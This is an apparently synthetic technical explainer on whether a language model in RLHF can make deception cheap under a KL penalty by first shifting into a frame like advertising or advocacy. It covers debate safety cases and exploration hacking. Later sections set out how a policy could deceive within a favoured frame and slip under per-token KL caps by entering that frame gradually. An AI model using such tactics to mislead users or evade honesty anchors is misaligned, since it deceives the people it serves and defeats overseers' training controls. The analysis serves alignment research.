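# Can a language model make deception cheap under a KL penalty by first changing the context?

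## What does a KL penalty charge for, and why anchor a model to an honest reference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own output. The model writes an answer, a person or another model scores it, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores are fallible, and optimising hard for them tends to produce text that scores well but is otherwise bad. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the earlier version is honest, the penalty might keep the trained one honest too.

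One objection to that hope is that the trained model may be penalized once for changing its tone, then deceive with little further penalty. Suppose a customer asks whether an air purifier removes carbon monoxide, which it does not. After a sober opening, the earlier model gives a false "yes" a low probability, so the penalty for writing it is high. But if the trained model opens like an advertisement, with something about the purifier that families trust, the earlier model assigns a much higher probability to the claim that the purifier clears every harmful gas, because advertisements exaggerate and it was trained on many of them.

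### What the penalty measures

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, so it defines a probability distribution over texts. The *policy*, written π, is the model in training. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a fixed model that the training program compares with the policy, usually the pretrained or instruction-tuned model from which training started. The *judge* is the person or machine that gives a verdict on an answer y to a prompt x, and the *reward* r is the number derived from that verdict.

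The divergence is then an average over text that the policy itself writes:

KL(π || π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. An answer that is e times (about 2.7 times) less likely under the reference costs one nat more. The training objective sets this cost against the reward:

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

The *penalty coefficient* β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. In practice, the program adds up the log-probability gap token by token, while the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

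The order of the two models inside the brackets matters because the average runs over the policy's own text, so the penalty applies only where the policy puts probability. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this direction lets a policy concentrate on one kind of text that is likely under the reference and ignore the others. If a policy gives up sober answers altogether, the penalty depends on how rare its remaining text is under the reference, with no separate penalty for the missing sober answers.

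In a made-up example, the purifier question has only two possible answers, the tokens "Yes" and "No", and the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1. The judge knows nothing about purifiers and likes good news, so "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and "No" earns 0. β is 0.5.

| Policy's probability of "Yes" | Expected reward | KL in nats | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (same as the reference) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
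| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

A policy that lies every time has a KL divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, from the reference, and at this penalty coefficient the resulting penalty is larger than the reward. The best policy lies a little under half the time, which is much less than it would without the penalty but still more than four times as often as the reference.

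### The optimum, and where truth comes into it

The best policy has a closed form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. That quantity equals KL(π || π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best π is π*. In the example, "Yes" gets a weight of 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for "No", which gives the 0.45 in the table.

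Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward serves as the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. They note that without the penalty, the ideal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on a few texts if they tie.

The optimal policy's odds on the truth against a lie are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β), where the gap is the truth's reward minus the lie's. The lie becomes more likely than the truth when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of the reference's odds on the truth. In the example, the lie's advantage is 1 and β is 0.5, which gives 2. The reference's odds are nine to one, and log 9 is about 2.2, so the truth remains slightly more likely. At β = 0.4 the advantage divided by β would be 2.5, and the lie would be more likely.

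Truth can affect the result only through the reward, if the judge can recognise it, or through the reference, if the reference gives it more probability. The KL term doesn't test whether a sentence is true. The formula reweights the reference's probabilities, which depend on the text so far, and the objection relies on this dependence. Suppose that after the advertising opening the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8. Lying every time now has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from the reference instead of 2.30, and with the same judge and the same β the best policy lies 97% of the time. Producing the opening also adds to the divergence, so the objection works only if that addition is small compared with the reduction.

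An honest reference also cannot make lying impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that text with zero probability under the reference would stay impossible, but language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero. Whole sequences can still be extremely unlikely. The same work notes that large models do not reach the exact optimum, because training samples answers and updates the model step by step, so π* is best understood as the policy that ideal training would produce.

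### Why overseers would want the anchor

When a judge can check every answer, the reward alone can favour the truth. Anchoring the model to an honest reference matters when the judge can't check them all and some convincing falsehoods get a higher reward than the honest answer.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a case of this kind. They gave the highest reward to lies that a lie detector missed, a lower reward to the truth, and the lowest to lies that the detector caught. The reference model was fine-tuned from a chat model that already had honesty training. With a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, the trained model's deception rate fell towards zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of its answers were lies that got past the detector. With a detector that caught around 90% of lies, β made much less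 difference. So an anchor can keep a model honest even when the reward favours lying, at least when β is high enough and the prompts resemble theirs.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a weak judge, with KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Measured by a stronger judge used as the gold standard, the model exploited the weak judge to a similar degree at every weight. This does not contradict Cundy and Gleave, because the anchor was the starting model and exploiting a judge need not involve lying. But it is hard to treat a KL penalty as a general fix for a bad reward given this result.

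The need for an honest anchor is perhaps clearest in *debate*, a scheme that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising models more capable than their judges. Two models argue over an answer, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. The debaters usually narrow the dispute, step by step, to a sub-question small enough for the judge to settle. If an opponent can reliably expose lies, a debater that lies will lose, so honest play would be an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither debater could raise its expected payoff by switching to a different policy.

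An equilibrium on paper is some way from a trained model. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. There are four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the game.
2. In any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
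3. The error rate does not drift upwards during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate the errors that remain.

The evidence for the first claim is weak. Buhl and colleagues support the idea that training could find the equilibrium in reasonable time with a result about games small enough to write out as a table. They call this evidence weak because debate between language models is not that kind of game. Gradient descent might settle in a local optimum. The models might also avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust guarantee against it and describe this as a major gap. For the third claim, they propose continuing debate training throughout deployment.

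Most theory of debate takes an equilibrium as its starting point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a protocol in which the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error parameter. The guarantee assumes that training converges to an equilibrium, that conclusions do not depend on a small set of evidence, and that debaters make only claims to which they know the answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds very little earlier work on how learning proceeds in debate, and the repeated-game models it reviews assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. Many theorems also show only that honesty is *a* winning strategy, so there may be others. Experiments have begun to test debate in practice, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training prevented a collapse in judge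 accuracy.

Debaters that start near honest play and are penalized for every nat of divergence from an honest reference should be less likely to move to another equilibrium or to abandon honesty whenever the judge makes a mistake. The anchor would support the first and third claims, alongside the exploration guarantees and continued training on which Buhl and colleagues rely, but only to the extent that the reference gives lying a low probability. This is harder to ensure in a debate, because the format invites one-sided advocacy, and a reference trained on human argument may give spin a fairly high probability from the first token.

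### Deception, fiction and advocacy

*Deception* here means text that leads its reader or judge to a false belief that the model itself represents as false. An honest mistake doesn't count, because the model doesn't represent the belief as false. Openly labelled fiction, such as a story about a miraculous purifier, doesn't count either, however improbable its contents, because it doesn't mislead anyone who knows it is a story.

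Advocacy is harder to classify. A lawyer's closing speech leaves things out, and everyone knows it. If a model says it is arguing one side and the judge allows for that, one-sidedness alone is not deception. It becomes deception when it leads the judge to believe something false that the model represents as false. The purifier answer is deceptive, even in an advertising voice, if it leads the customer to trust the device to protect against carbon monoxide. A change of frame (the kind of text the reference is in effect continuing) can change a sentence's probability under the reference, and therefore its KL penalty, without changing what the reader comes to believe.

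For the purposes of their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define honesty differently, as outputting correct answers. This is easier to score, but they acknowledge that debate over whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, or a poor choice of framing. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make a related point formally in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater can tilt its reports too slightly to lose the debate, yet the information it conveys about some unrelated hidden matter can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present, in what order and with what framing.

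### How far developers still use the penalty

According to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a KL penalty relative to a reference. In *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models set a target for the divergence, called a *KL budget*, and used a controller to raise or lower β to meet it. Open-instruct, a public training codebase, now uses a fixed β of 0.05.

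Developers have tended to weaken or drop the KL penalty when training models for reasoning and tool use. A program can often check the answers in this work, so developers worry less that the model will fool a judge and more that the penalty will slow learning. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model for coding and agent work, removed the KL term from reasoning training to speed up improvement. According to Lambert's lecture, Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Lambert's team found with its terminal agent, TMax, that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and settled on β = 0. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength of the penalty by domain, and the penalty can be weak or absent for mathematics. Removing the penalty can also help with graded, open-ended work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists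 Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), results improved without it after a certain amount of training.

Some teams keep a very small penalty to stabilize training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without one, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained a model to write database queries, used a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Accuracy kept rising past the point where a run with no penalty levelled off. Penalties this small would do little to discourage deception. At β = 0.001, a falsehood about 22,000 times less likely under the reference than under the policy adds 10 nats to the KL term, which lowers the reward by 0.01.

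With β at zero, the objective [makes no mention of the starting model](#), and its honesty offers no protection through the penalty.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this setting opens the way to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model could do before. The model may still stay somewhat close to its starting point. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favoured solutions near the original, with or without a penalty. But that is a tendency of the training method, and a developer cannot set its strength. The objection that a model can lower the KL penalty on deception by first changing the context therefore applies mainly to training where a fallible judge supplies the reward and β is large enough to matter, including any debate scheme that deliberately adds an honest anchor.

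## How can a few opening tokens make the rest of a deceptive answer cheap?

The KL divergence over a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). With a simple model of the reference policy, we can therefore calculate how much an advertising opening adds to the divergence separately from how much the lies after it add.

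### The reference as a mixture of frames

Pretraining text comes from encyclopedias, novels, product pages, court filings, forum arguments and much else. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a model's distribution over texts as a weighted sum of components, which one can think of as the distributions of text from different sources. With just two frames, sales copy (F) and everything else (G), the reference's probability for an answer y is

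π_ref(y) = w · P_F(y) + (1 − w) · P_G(y)

Here P_F(y) is the probability of y in sales copy, P_G(y) is its probability in other text, and w is the weight on sales copy after the customer's question and before the answer begins.

The weights apply to whole texts. If the reference instead mixed the frames afresh at every token, always with weight w on sales copy, an exaggeration would get no help from a page of advertising before it. With whole texts, the mix for the next token depends on the text so far. Wolf and colleagues derive the dependence from Bayes' rule. After a stretch of text s,

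odds of F after s = w/(1 − w) × P_F(s)/P_G(s)

So a phrase that is five times as common in sales copy as elsewhere multiplies the odds on sales copy by five.

We can decompose any distribution like this in countless ways, so we learn little about real models from the formula alone. The substantive assumption is that a model's text falls into a fairly small number of distinct frames, each usually lasting longer than a sentence. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar picture, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. An instruction-tuned reference would then put most of its probability on a helpful assistant's voice and a little on the voices of salesmen, novelists and debaters.

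Two papers offer some quantitative support. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how a persona would answer yes-or-no questions, then measured how often the model answered a new question in character. The share rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, which is the curve Bayes' rule gives when each example adds to the log-odds. Their fitted formula, which also covered direct interventions on the model's activations, predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looked for the same shift inside an instruction-tuned model. It expressed the model's hidden state as a blend of directions, one for each persona, and tracked the blend as statements from one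 persona accumulated. That persona's coefficient ended at 0.96, averaged over three personas.

### What the opening costs, token by token

Suppose w is 0.002 and the policy's distribution is exactly P_F, the distribution of sales copy. Suppose also that every token it writes is five times as likely in sales copy as in other text. (Real tokens vary a lot, and "the" gives almost no evidence about the frame.) The KL penalty for each token is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in sales copy to its probability under the reference.

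| Token | Weight on sales copy before it | Cost in nats | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 1.57 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 1.43 | 4.61 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 1.02 | 5.63 |
| 5 | 0.556 | 0.44 | 6.07 |
| 6 | 0.862 | 0.12 | 6.18 |
| 7 | 0.969 | 0.03 | 6.21 |
| 8 | 0.994 | 0.01 | 6.21 |

Five tokens account for nearly all of the KL penalty. After eight tokens, the policy can keep writing sales copy with almost no further penalty, because the reference model then also predicts sales copy.

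The total KL penalty is also limited, however long the advertisement is. By Bayes' rule, P_F(s)/π_ref(s) equals the weight on sales copy after s divided by w, the weight at the start. The penalty so far is the logarithm of this ratio. Since the weight cannot exceed 1, the total cannot exceed log(1/w), which is 6.21 nats here.

Cohen and colleagues use the same upper limit in a much more general theorem. Their reference is an idealised Bayesian predictor that mixes over every computable way of continuing a text and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program in the mixture, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to a policy with near-maximal reward. Because the two programs make the same predictions before the event, the longer one keeps a fixed share of the shorter one's weight, however much honest text comes first. The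 length of the extra code therefore limits the KL divergence that switching adds, however long the new behaviour lasts. No real model is a predictor of this kind, and the theorem's policy starts after an event instead of writing an opening, but the KL divergence stops growing for the same reason.

Wolf and colleagues give a formula for how quickly the remaining cost falls. If each sentence contributes at least d nats of evidence for a component, then after n sentences the divergence between that component and the full model, measured on the next sentence, is below

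log(1 + exp(log(1/w) − d·n))

This falls roughly linearly until the evidence matches log(1/w), then drops quickly to zero. To check the formula on Llama 2 13B chat, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the disagreeable component. They then gave both models text that the copy had written, and their fit put the turning point at about three sentences.

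In the same work, rough estimates of log(1/w) for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration in LLaMA models run from 18 to 30 nats, far above the 6.2 in the example. Chat training is meant to remove these traits, and a sales pitch in reply to a shopping question may well be much more probable. Still, the estimates are a reason not to assume that every frame can be entered at a small KL penalty.

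An experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) comes closer to measuring the KL divergence directly. G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, using system prompts that cast it as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then computed the surprise (negative log-probability) of each token in the reply under both the role prompt and a plain assistant prompt. The difference estimates the KL divergence per token between a policy that speaks in the role and a reference with only the plain prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high under the plain prompt as under the role prompt. By token 80, the gap had narrowed.

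These are running averages from the start of the reply, so a narrowing gap means that later tokens incur a smaller penalty than earlier ones, but not that the penalty reached zero. The sample is also small, with three voices and one question, and a pirate voice is easier to recognise than a slightly slanted product description. G. offers the Bayesian explanation only as speculation.

Real models may also update more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. In the fits by Bigelow and colleagues, the evidence grew as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below one. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds in the table grew with the number of tokens to the power 0.7. The KL penalty for the same kind of opening would then be about 10 nats instead of 6.2. The ceiling of log(1/w) holds for an ideal mixture, but the penalty keeps growing for longer if the reference model updates slowly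 when it reads an advertisement.

### What the deception costs

So far the policy has only changed its tone. To include the deception, let A be any set of answers, such as advertisements that convince the customer that the purifier removes carbon monoxide. A simple policy for landing in A is to draw answers from the reference and throw them away until one falls in A. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering of this sort as the simplest way to sample from a model with a new constraint. The filtered policy gives each answer in A the probability π_ref(y)/π_ref(A), so the log ratio is the same for every answer it ever writes:

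log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(A)] − log π_ref(y) = −log π_ref(A)

The KL divergence is the average of this constant, so it is exactly −log π_ref(A).

No other policy that always lands in A can do it more cheaply. For any such policy,

KL(π || π_ref) = KL(π || π_ref(·|A)) − log π_ref(A)

where π_ref(·|A) is the filtered policy. The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when π is the filtered policy itself. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves this for training with a pass-or-fail reward, where A is the set of answers that pass. Nothing in the proof depends on the mixture model. It holds for any reference that gives A some probability, including a slow one, as long as π_ref(A) is the probability the reference really gives.

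Now let F be the event that the answer opens as an advertisement and stays one, and D the event that it deceives the customer. The probability of both is π_ref(F) × π_ref(D|F), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

cost = −log π_ref(F) − log π_ref(D|F)

The first term is essentially the *entry cost*, the KL divergence on the tokens that set the frame. The second is the *continuation cost*, the KL divergence on the tokens that follow. Suppose one in 500 of the reference model's answers would be an advertisement, and half of those would make the false claim. Then π_ref(F) is 0.002 and π_ref(D|F) is 0.5, so the entry cost is 6.2 nats, the continuation cost is 0.7, and the total is 6.9.

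A deceptive answer in a sober, factual voice might need nine false statements to be convincing, about filters, test results and so on. If each has a probability of one in ten given those before it, the whole answer has a probability of one in a billion. Always writing answers of this kind gives a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, which is 13.8 nats more than the advertising route.

The one-in-ten figure may be too low for the later statements. A false claim about test results is evidence that the writer is careless or dishonest, so the reference model may assign a higher probability to the next falsehood. In the mixture model, this is another change of frame, and the first few lies are the frame-setting tokens.

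### Why this is not a discount

It is tempting to describe the 13.8 nats as a discount that the policy gets for choosing its opening well. But the reference's total probability of deception is the sum over all frames:

π_ref(D) = 0.001 + 0.000000001

A policy that always deceives, however it does so, must have a KL divergence from the reference of at least −log π_ref(D), which is 6.9 nats. No opening can lower this bound, because deceptive advertisements are a subset of deceptive answers and so cannot be more probable than all deceptive answers together. The earlier figure of 20.7 nats was for one especially improbable way of deceiving. Changing the frame lets the policy deceive in the way where the reference's probability of deception is already concentrated.

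Splitting the same probability among more frames doesn't have to increase the KL penalty. If the 0.001 were spread evenly over ten frames, a policy that used all ten equally would still incur a penalty of 6.9 nats, though using only one would raise it to 9.2.

A developer would therefore need to know how often a reference deceives across all frames. Testing it only on sober answers would suggest a deception rate of one in a billion, when the true rate is a million times higher because of a frame that appears in one answer out of 500. If the total rate across all frames really were one in a billion, a clever opening wouldn't help. The objection is therefore about how often references deceive in frames that nobody has checked.

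Occasional deception is cheaper still. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can land in A with frequency μ:

μ log(μ/π_ref(A)) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − π_ref(A)))

With π_ref(A) at 0.001, deceiving in half of all answers adds about 2.8 nats to the KL divergence, and deceiving in a tenth of them adds about 0.4. A policy that gives deceptive advertisements to one customer in ten would have made them a hundred times more frequent, but would still be very close to its reference by this measure.

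The policy can favor the route with the lower KL penalty without planning to. In the closed-form optimum, answers with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. If lies in a sober style and lies in an advertising style earn the same reward, the optimal policy writes about a million advertising lies for each sober one because the reference model does.

### Four conditions

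Opening tokens can keep the KL penalty for deception low only if the frame they set has appreciable probability under the reference model, deception is common within that frame, the frame lasts as long as the deception, and the answer still earns its reward. One can express a shortfall in any of these conditions in nats.

The KL penalty depends equally on the probability of the frame and the rate of deception within it, and making either one ten times smaller adds 2.3 nats. A very common frame in which deception is rare can therefore incur the same penalty as a rare frame in which deception is very common. All these probabilities are conditional on the prompt. If a customer asks for a sales pitch, most of the penalty for entering that frame disappears. In a debate, adopting an advocate's voice may add no penalty, so the total depends almost entirely on how often advocates deceive in the reference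 model's text. Fiction contains many false statements, but it is rarely deceptive when openly labelled as fiction. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models say false things in each frame.

The two-component formula makes persistence easy to overlook because it assumes that a text never changes frame. A real product page may turn into a table of specifications or a safety notice, and a story may end and be followed by the author's comments. Suppose that the reference has a 0.5% chance of leaving the advertising frame at each token. The chance of staying for 400 tokens is 0.995 to the power 400, or about 0.13, which adds 2 nats to the KL divergence and raises the example's total from 6.9 to 8.9. With a 5% chance of leaving per token, the addition is 20.5 nats, and the advertising route then has a higher KL divergence than the sober one. The frame has to last only until the final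 false claim, though, so a policy that deceives early can avoid much of this increase.

The usual intuition is that sustained misbehaviour must cost more the longer it goes on. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a version of this for models that learn to reason without answer labels. If a policy forces its answers to agree by degrading its reasoning, and this means a systematic departure from the reference at a constant fraction of positions, the KL cost grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The proof assigns each of those positions some fixed minimum cost. After a change of frame, the policy and the reference can agree at nearly every position, so there may be no such minimum, or only a tiny one. With a 0.5% chance of leaving the frame, the cost does still grow with length, but by just 0.005 nats per token. (An average taken over all the tokens would make the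 entry cost look small as well.)

The last condition is how the judge treats answers that sound like advertisements. If it marks them down, a deduction of δ from the reward has the same effect as δ/β nats of extra divergence. With β at 0.1, a deduction of 0.3 is equivalent to 3 nats and raises the example's effective divergence from 6.9 to 9.9 nats. If the judge disregards everything in an advertisement, the deception earns no reward, so changing the frame gains nothing even if it adds no divergence. If the judge rewards confident, friendly writing, that reward could offset part of the divergence needed to enter the frame.

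### When the policy switches

Suppose that every deceptive advertisement earns Δ more reward than any other answer, and that all other answers earn the same. As before, the optimal policy's odds are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β). If p is π_ref(A), the odds of deception are even when Δ = β · log((1 − p)/p). For p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 × log 999, or 0.69. To give deception that advantage on a scale from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best, the judge would have to be badly wrong, but not absurdly so. The sober route, at one in a billion, would need an advantage of 2.07, but the largest possible on this scale is 1.

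The table shows what fraction of the optimal policy's advertisements are deceptive at β = 0.1, with and without counting the 2 nats of KL divergence from keeping up the frame over 400 tokens.

| Reward advantage | No cost of persistence | 2 nats for persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 89% | 52% |
| 1.00 | 96% | 75% |
| 1.20 | 99% | 96% |

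The change is fairly abrupt. In the middle column, the share goes from 10% to 90% as the advantage rises by 0.44, and both this width and the switching point shrink in proportion to β. At the β of 0.05 that Open-instruct uses, an advantage of 0.35 would give even odds if the rewards were on the same scale. The scale matters because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the general point that the choice of penalty and its coefficient determine which distribution is optimal. A developer who lowers β slightly to speed up training may therefore shift the optimal distribution from mostly honest answers to mostly deceptive ones, even with the same judge and reference.

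These figures describe ideal training. Real training differs in ways that can favour or disfavour the advertising route. Sampling favours it even more strongly than the formula does, because training can reinforce only answers that the policy actually writes, and the policy usually starts out identical to the reference. Among the first 100,000 answers to questions like the customer's, about 100 would be deceptive advertisements, which is plenty for a training algorithm to reinforce them for their high scores. A sober lie with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear among those answers.

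A real policy's KL divergence from the reference can also be far above the minimum. The figure of 6.9 nats assumes that the policy produces the reference's deceptive advertisements in the same relative proportions. If the policy always produces the same advertisement, each word choice adds to the divergence. If each token of that advertisement has a probability of one half under the reference, even with the frame well established, 400 tokens add 277 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that training with a small β tends to make the policy collapse in this way, because a language model can represent a single memorised answer more easily than the filtered policy. In its toy example, nine of 27 possible three-token sequences earned the reward, and the policy could not link the last token to the first. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% of its probability on one sequence. The penalty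 for memorising three tokens is small, but at the same β, the penalty for memorising a page of advertising would far exceed any reward in the table.

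## Why can an average per-token figure hide the cost?

The 6.9 nats in the advertising example is the total for the whole answer. Divided by the number of tokens, it looks negligible, even though the policy deceives the customer every time. How the training program and the developer combine the divergences at individual tokens determines how much of the total the program penalises and how much the developer notices.

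### From tokens to a whole answer

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t|s_t) − log π_ref(y_t|s_t) ]

Here y_t is token number t, and s_t is the prompt plus the answer so far. Averaging both sides over answers that the policy writes gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

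KL(π || π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(·|s_t) || π_ref(·|s_t) ) ]

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove the rule in the same way for two versions of a model in training. The rule is exact and holds even when the tokens aren't independent.

Each term in the KL penalty compares how the policy and the reference would continue the text the policy has written so far. If the policy opens with advertising language, each later term compares how the two would continue an advertisement. No term compares the tenth sentence of the advertisement with what the reference would have written after a sober opening.

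### A sum, an average and a cap

If the deceptive advertisement is 400 tokens long, its 6.9 nats of divergence average about 0.017 nats per token, the same as if the policy had made every token 1.7% more likely than the reference does. The table shows four ways the 6.9 nats could be distributed across the tokens.

| Where the divergence falls | Sum in nats | Average per token | Largest single token |
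|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on one opening token | 6.9 | 0.017 | 6.2 |
| Mostly on five opening tokens | 6.9 | 0.017 | 1.6 |
| Evenly over the first 100 tokens | 6.9 | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| Evenly over all 400 tokens | 6.9 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

With β at 0.1, a summed penalty lowers the reward by 0.69 in every row, while a penalty averaged over tokens would lower it by only 0.0017. For answers of this length, averaging has the same effect as dividing β by 400. The reward advantage at which the optimal policy deceives half the time would fall from 0.69 to 0.0017, so almost any advantage for the lie would make the policy deceive at least that often. The policy could also halve the averaged penalty by making the advertisement twice as long, provided that the extra text was likely under the reference model.

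Dividing the KL term by answer length does less harm if the program also divides the reward term. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against each other, does this. The formula in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides both terms by answer length, so the balance between them at each token stays the same. The average is misleading when a program sets it against an undivided reward, or when a developer reads it as a measure of how far the model has moved.

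A *per-token cap* limits the divergence at any one token. Li and colleagues use one to filter the answers a model learns from, discarding the whole answer if any token exceeds the cap. Only the first two rows of the table would exceed a cap of 1 nat.

Some programs limit the average instead. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards an answer when its average divergence per token exceeds a threshold, and recommends a default of 0.05 nats. At that setting, a 400-token answer could total 20 nats and still pass. The paper's experiments used stricter thresholds, between 0.001 and 0.01, but even at 0.001, a 10,000-token agent transcript could total 10 nats and pass.

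These two filters compare the model in training with the slightly older copy that wrote the training text, so the model could pass them at every update and still end up far from an honest reference. They were not designed to keep a model honest, but the arithmetic would be the same if a developer applied such limits to the divergence from the reference.

Real training seems to concentrate its changes on a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed 0.69 nats. More than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence with one training recipe, and more than 98% with another. Average divergence was highest near the start of the answer.

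The few tokens that changed had a large effect on accuracy. The team let the original model write answers to competition mathematics problems but took tokens from the trained model at positions where the two diverged strongly. About 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers erased the gain. The team did not measure deception. Still, an average over all positions would have given little sign of a change that tripled the model's accuracy.

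### Entering the frame slowly

A policy can stay under a per-token cap by changing the frame gradually. If it spreads the 6.9 nats over 100 tokens, each token adds only about 0.07 nats. An answer might begin with a plain description of the purifier, move on to what owners like about it, and only later sound like an advertisement.

Suppose that in the mixture model from the previous section, each token is only 7% more common in sales copy than in other text, instead of five times as common. The weight on sales copy then rises from 0.002 to 0.63 over 100 tokens. By that point the policy has accumulated 5.8 of the 6.2 nats needed to enter the frame, but no token has contributed more than 0.07.

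A cap of 0.1 would not catch this, and neither would a cap of 0.05 if the policy took 140 tokens. A policy can stay under any fixed cap by spreading the same total divergence over enough tokens, as long as the text can change that smoothly. Developers cannot solve this by making the cap tiny, because useful training also produces large divergences at some tokens. In the Qwen team's experiments, the gain in accuracy depended on those tokens.

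Slow entry doesn't lower the total KL, however, so a summed penalty doesn't favor it. It also delays the point at which false claims add little to the penalty, and that point may come too late in a short answer or a debate with a strict word limit.

In mathematics training by Li and colleagues, neither a cap of 0.1 nats nor a limit of 0.002 on the average kept training stable alone, but using both did. Together, these limits would reject all four answers in the table, because even the lowest average, 0.017, is well above 0.002. A deceptive answer with the same total would need about 3,450 tokens to pass the limit on the average.

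### Averaging over prompts

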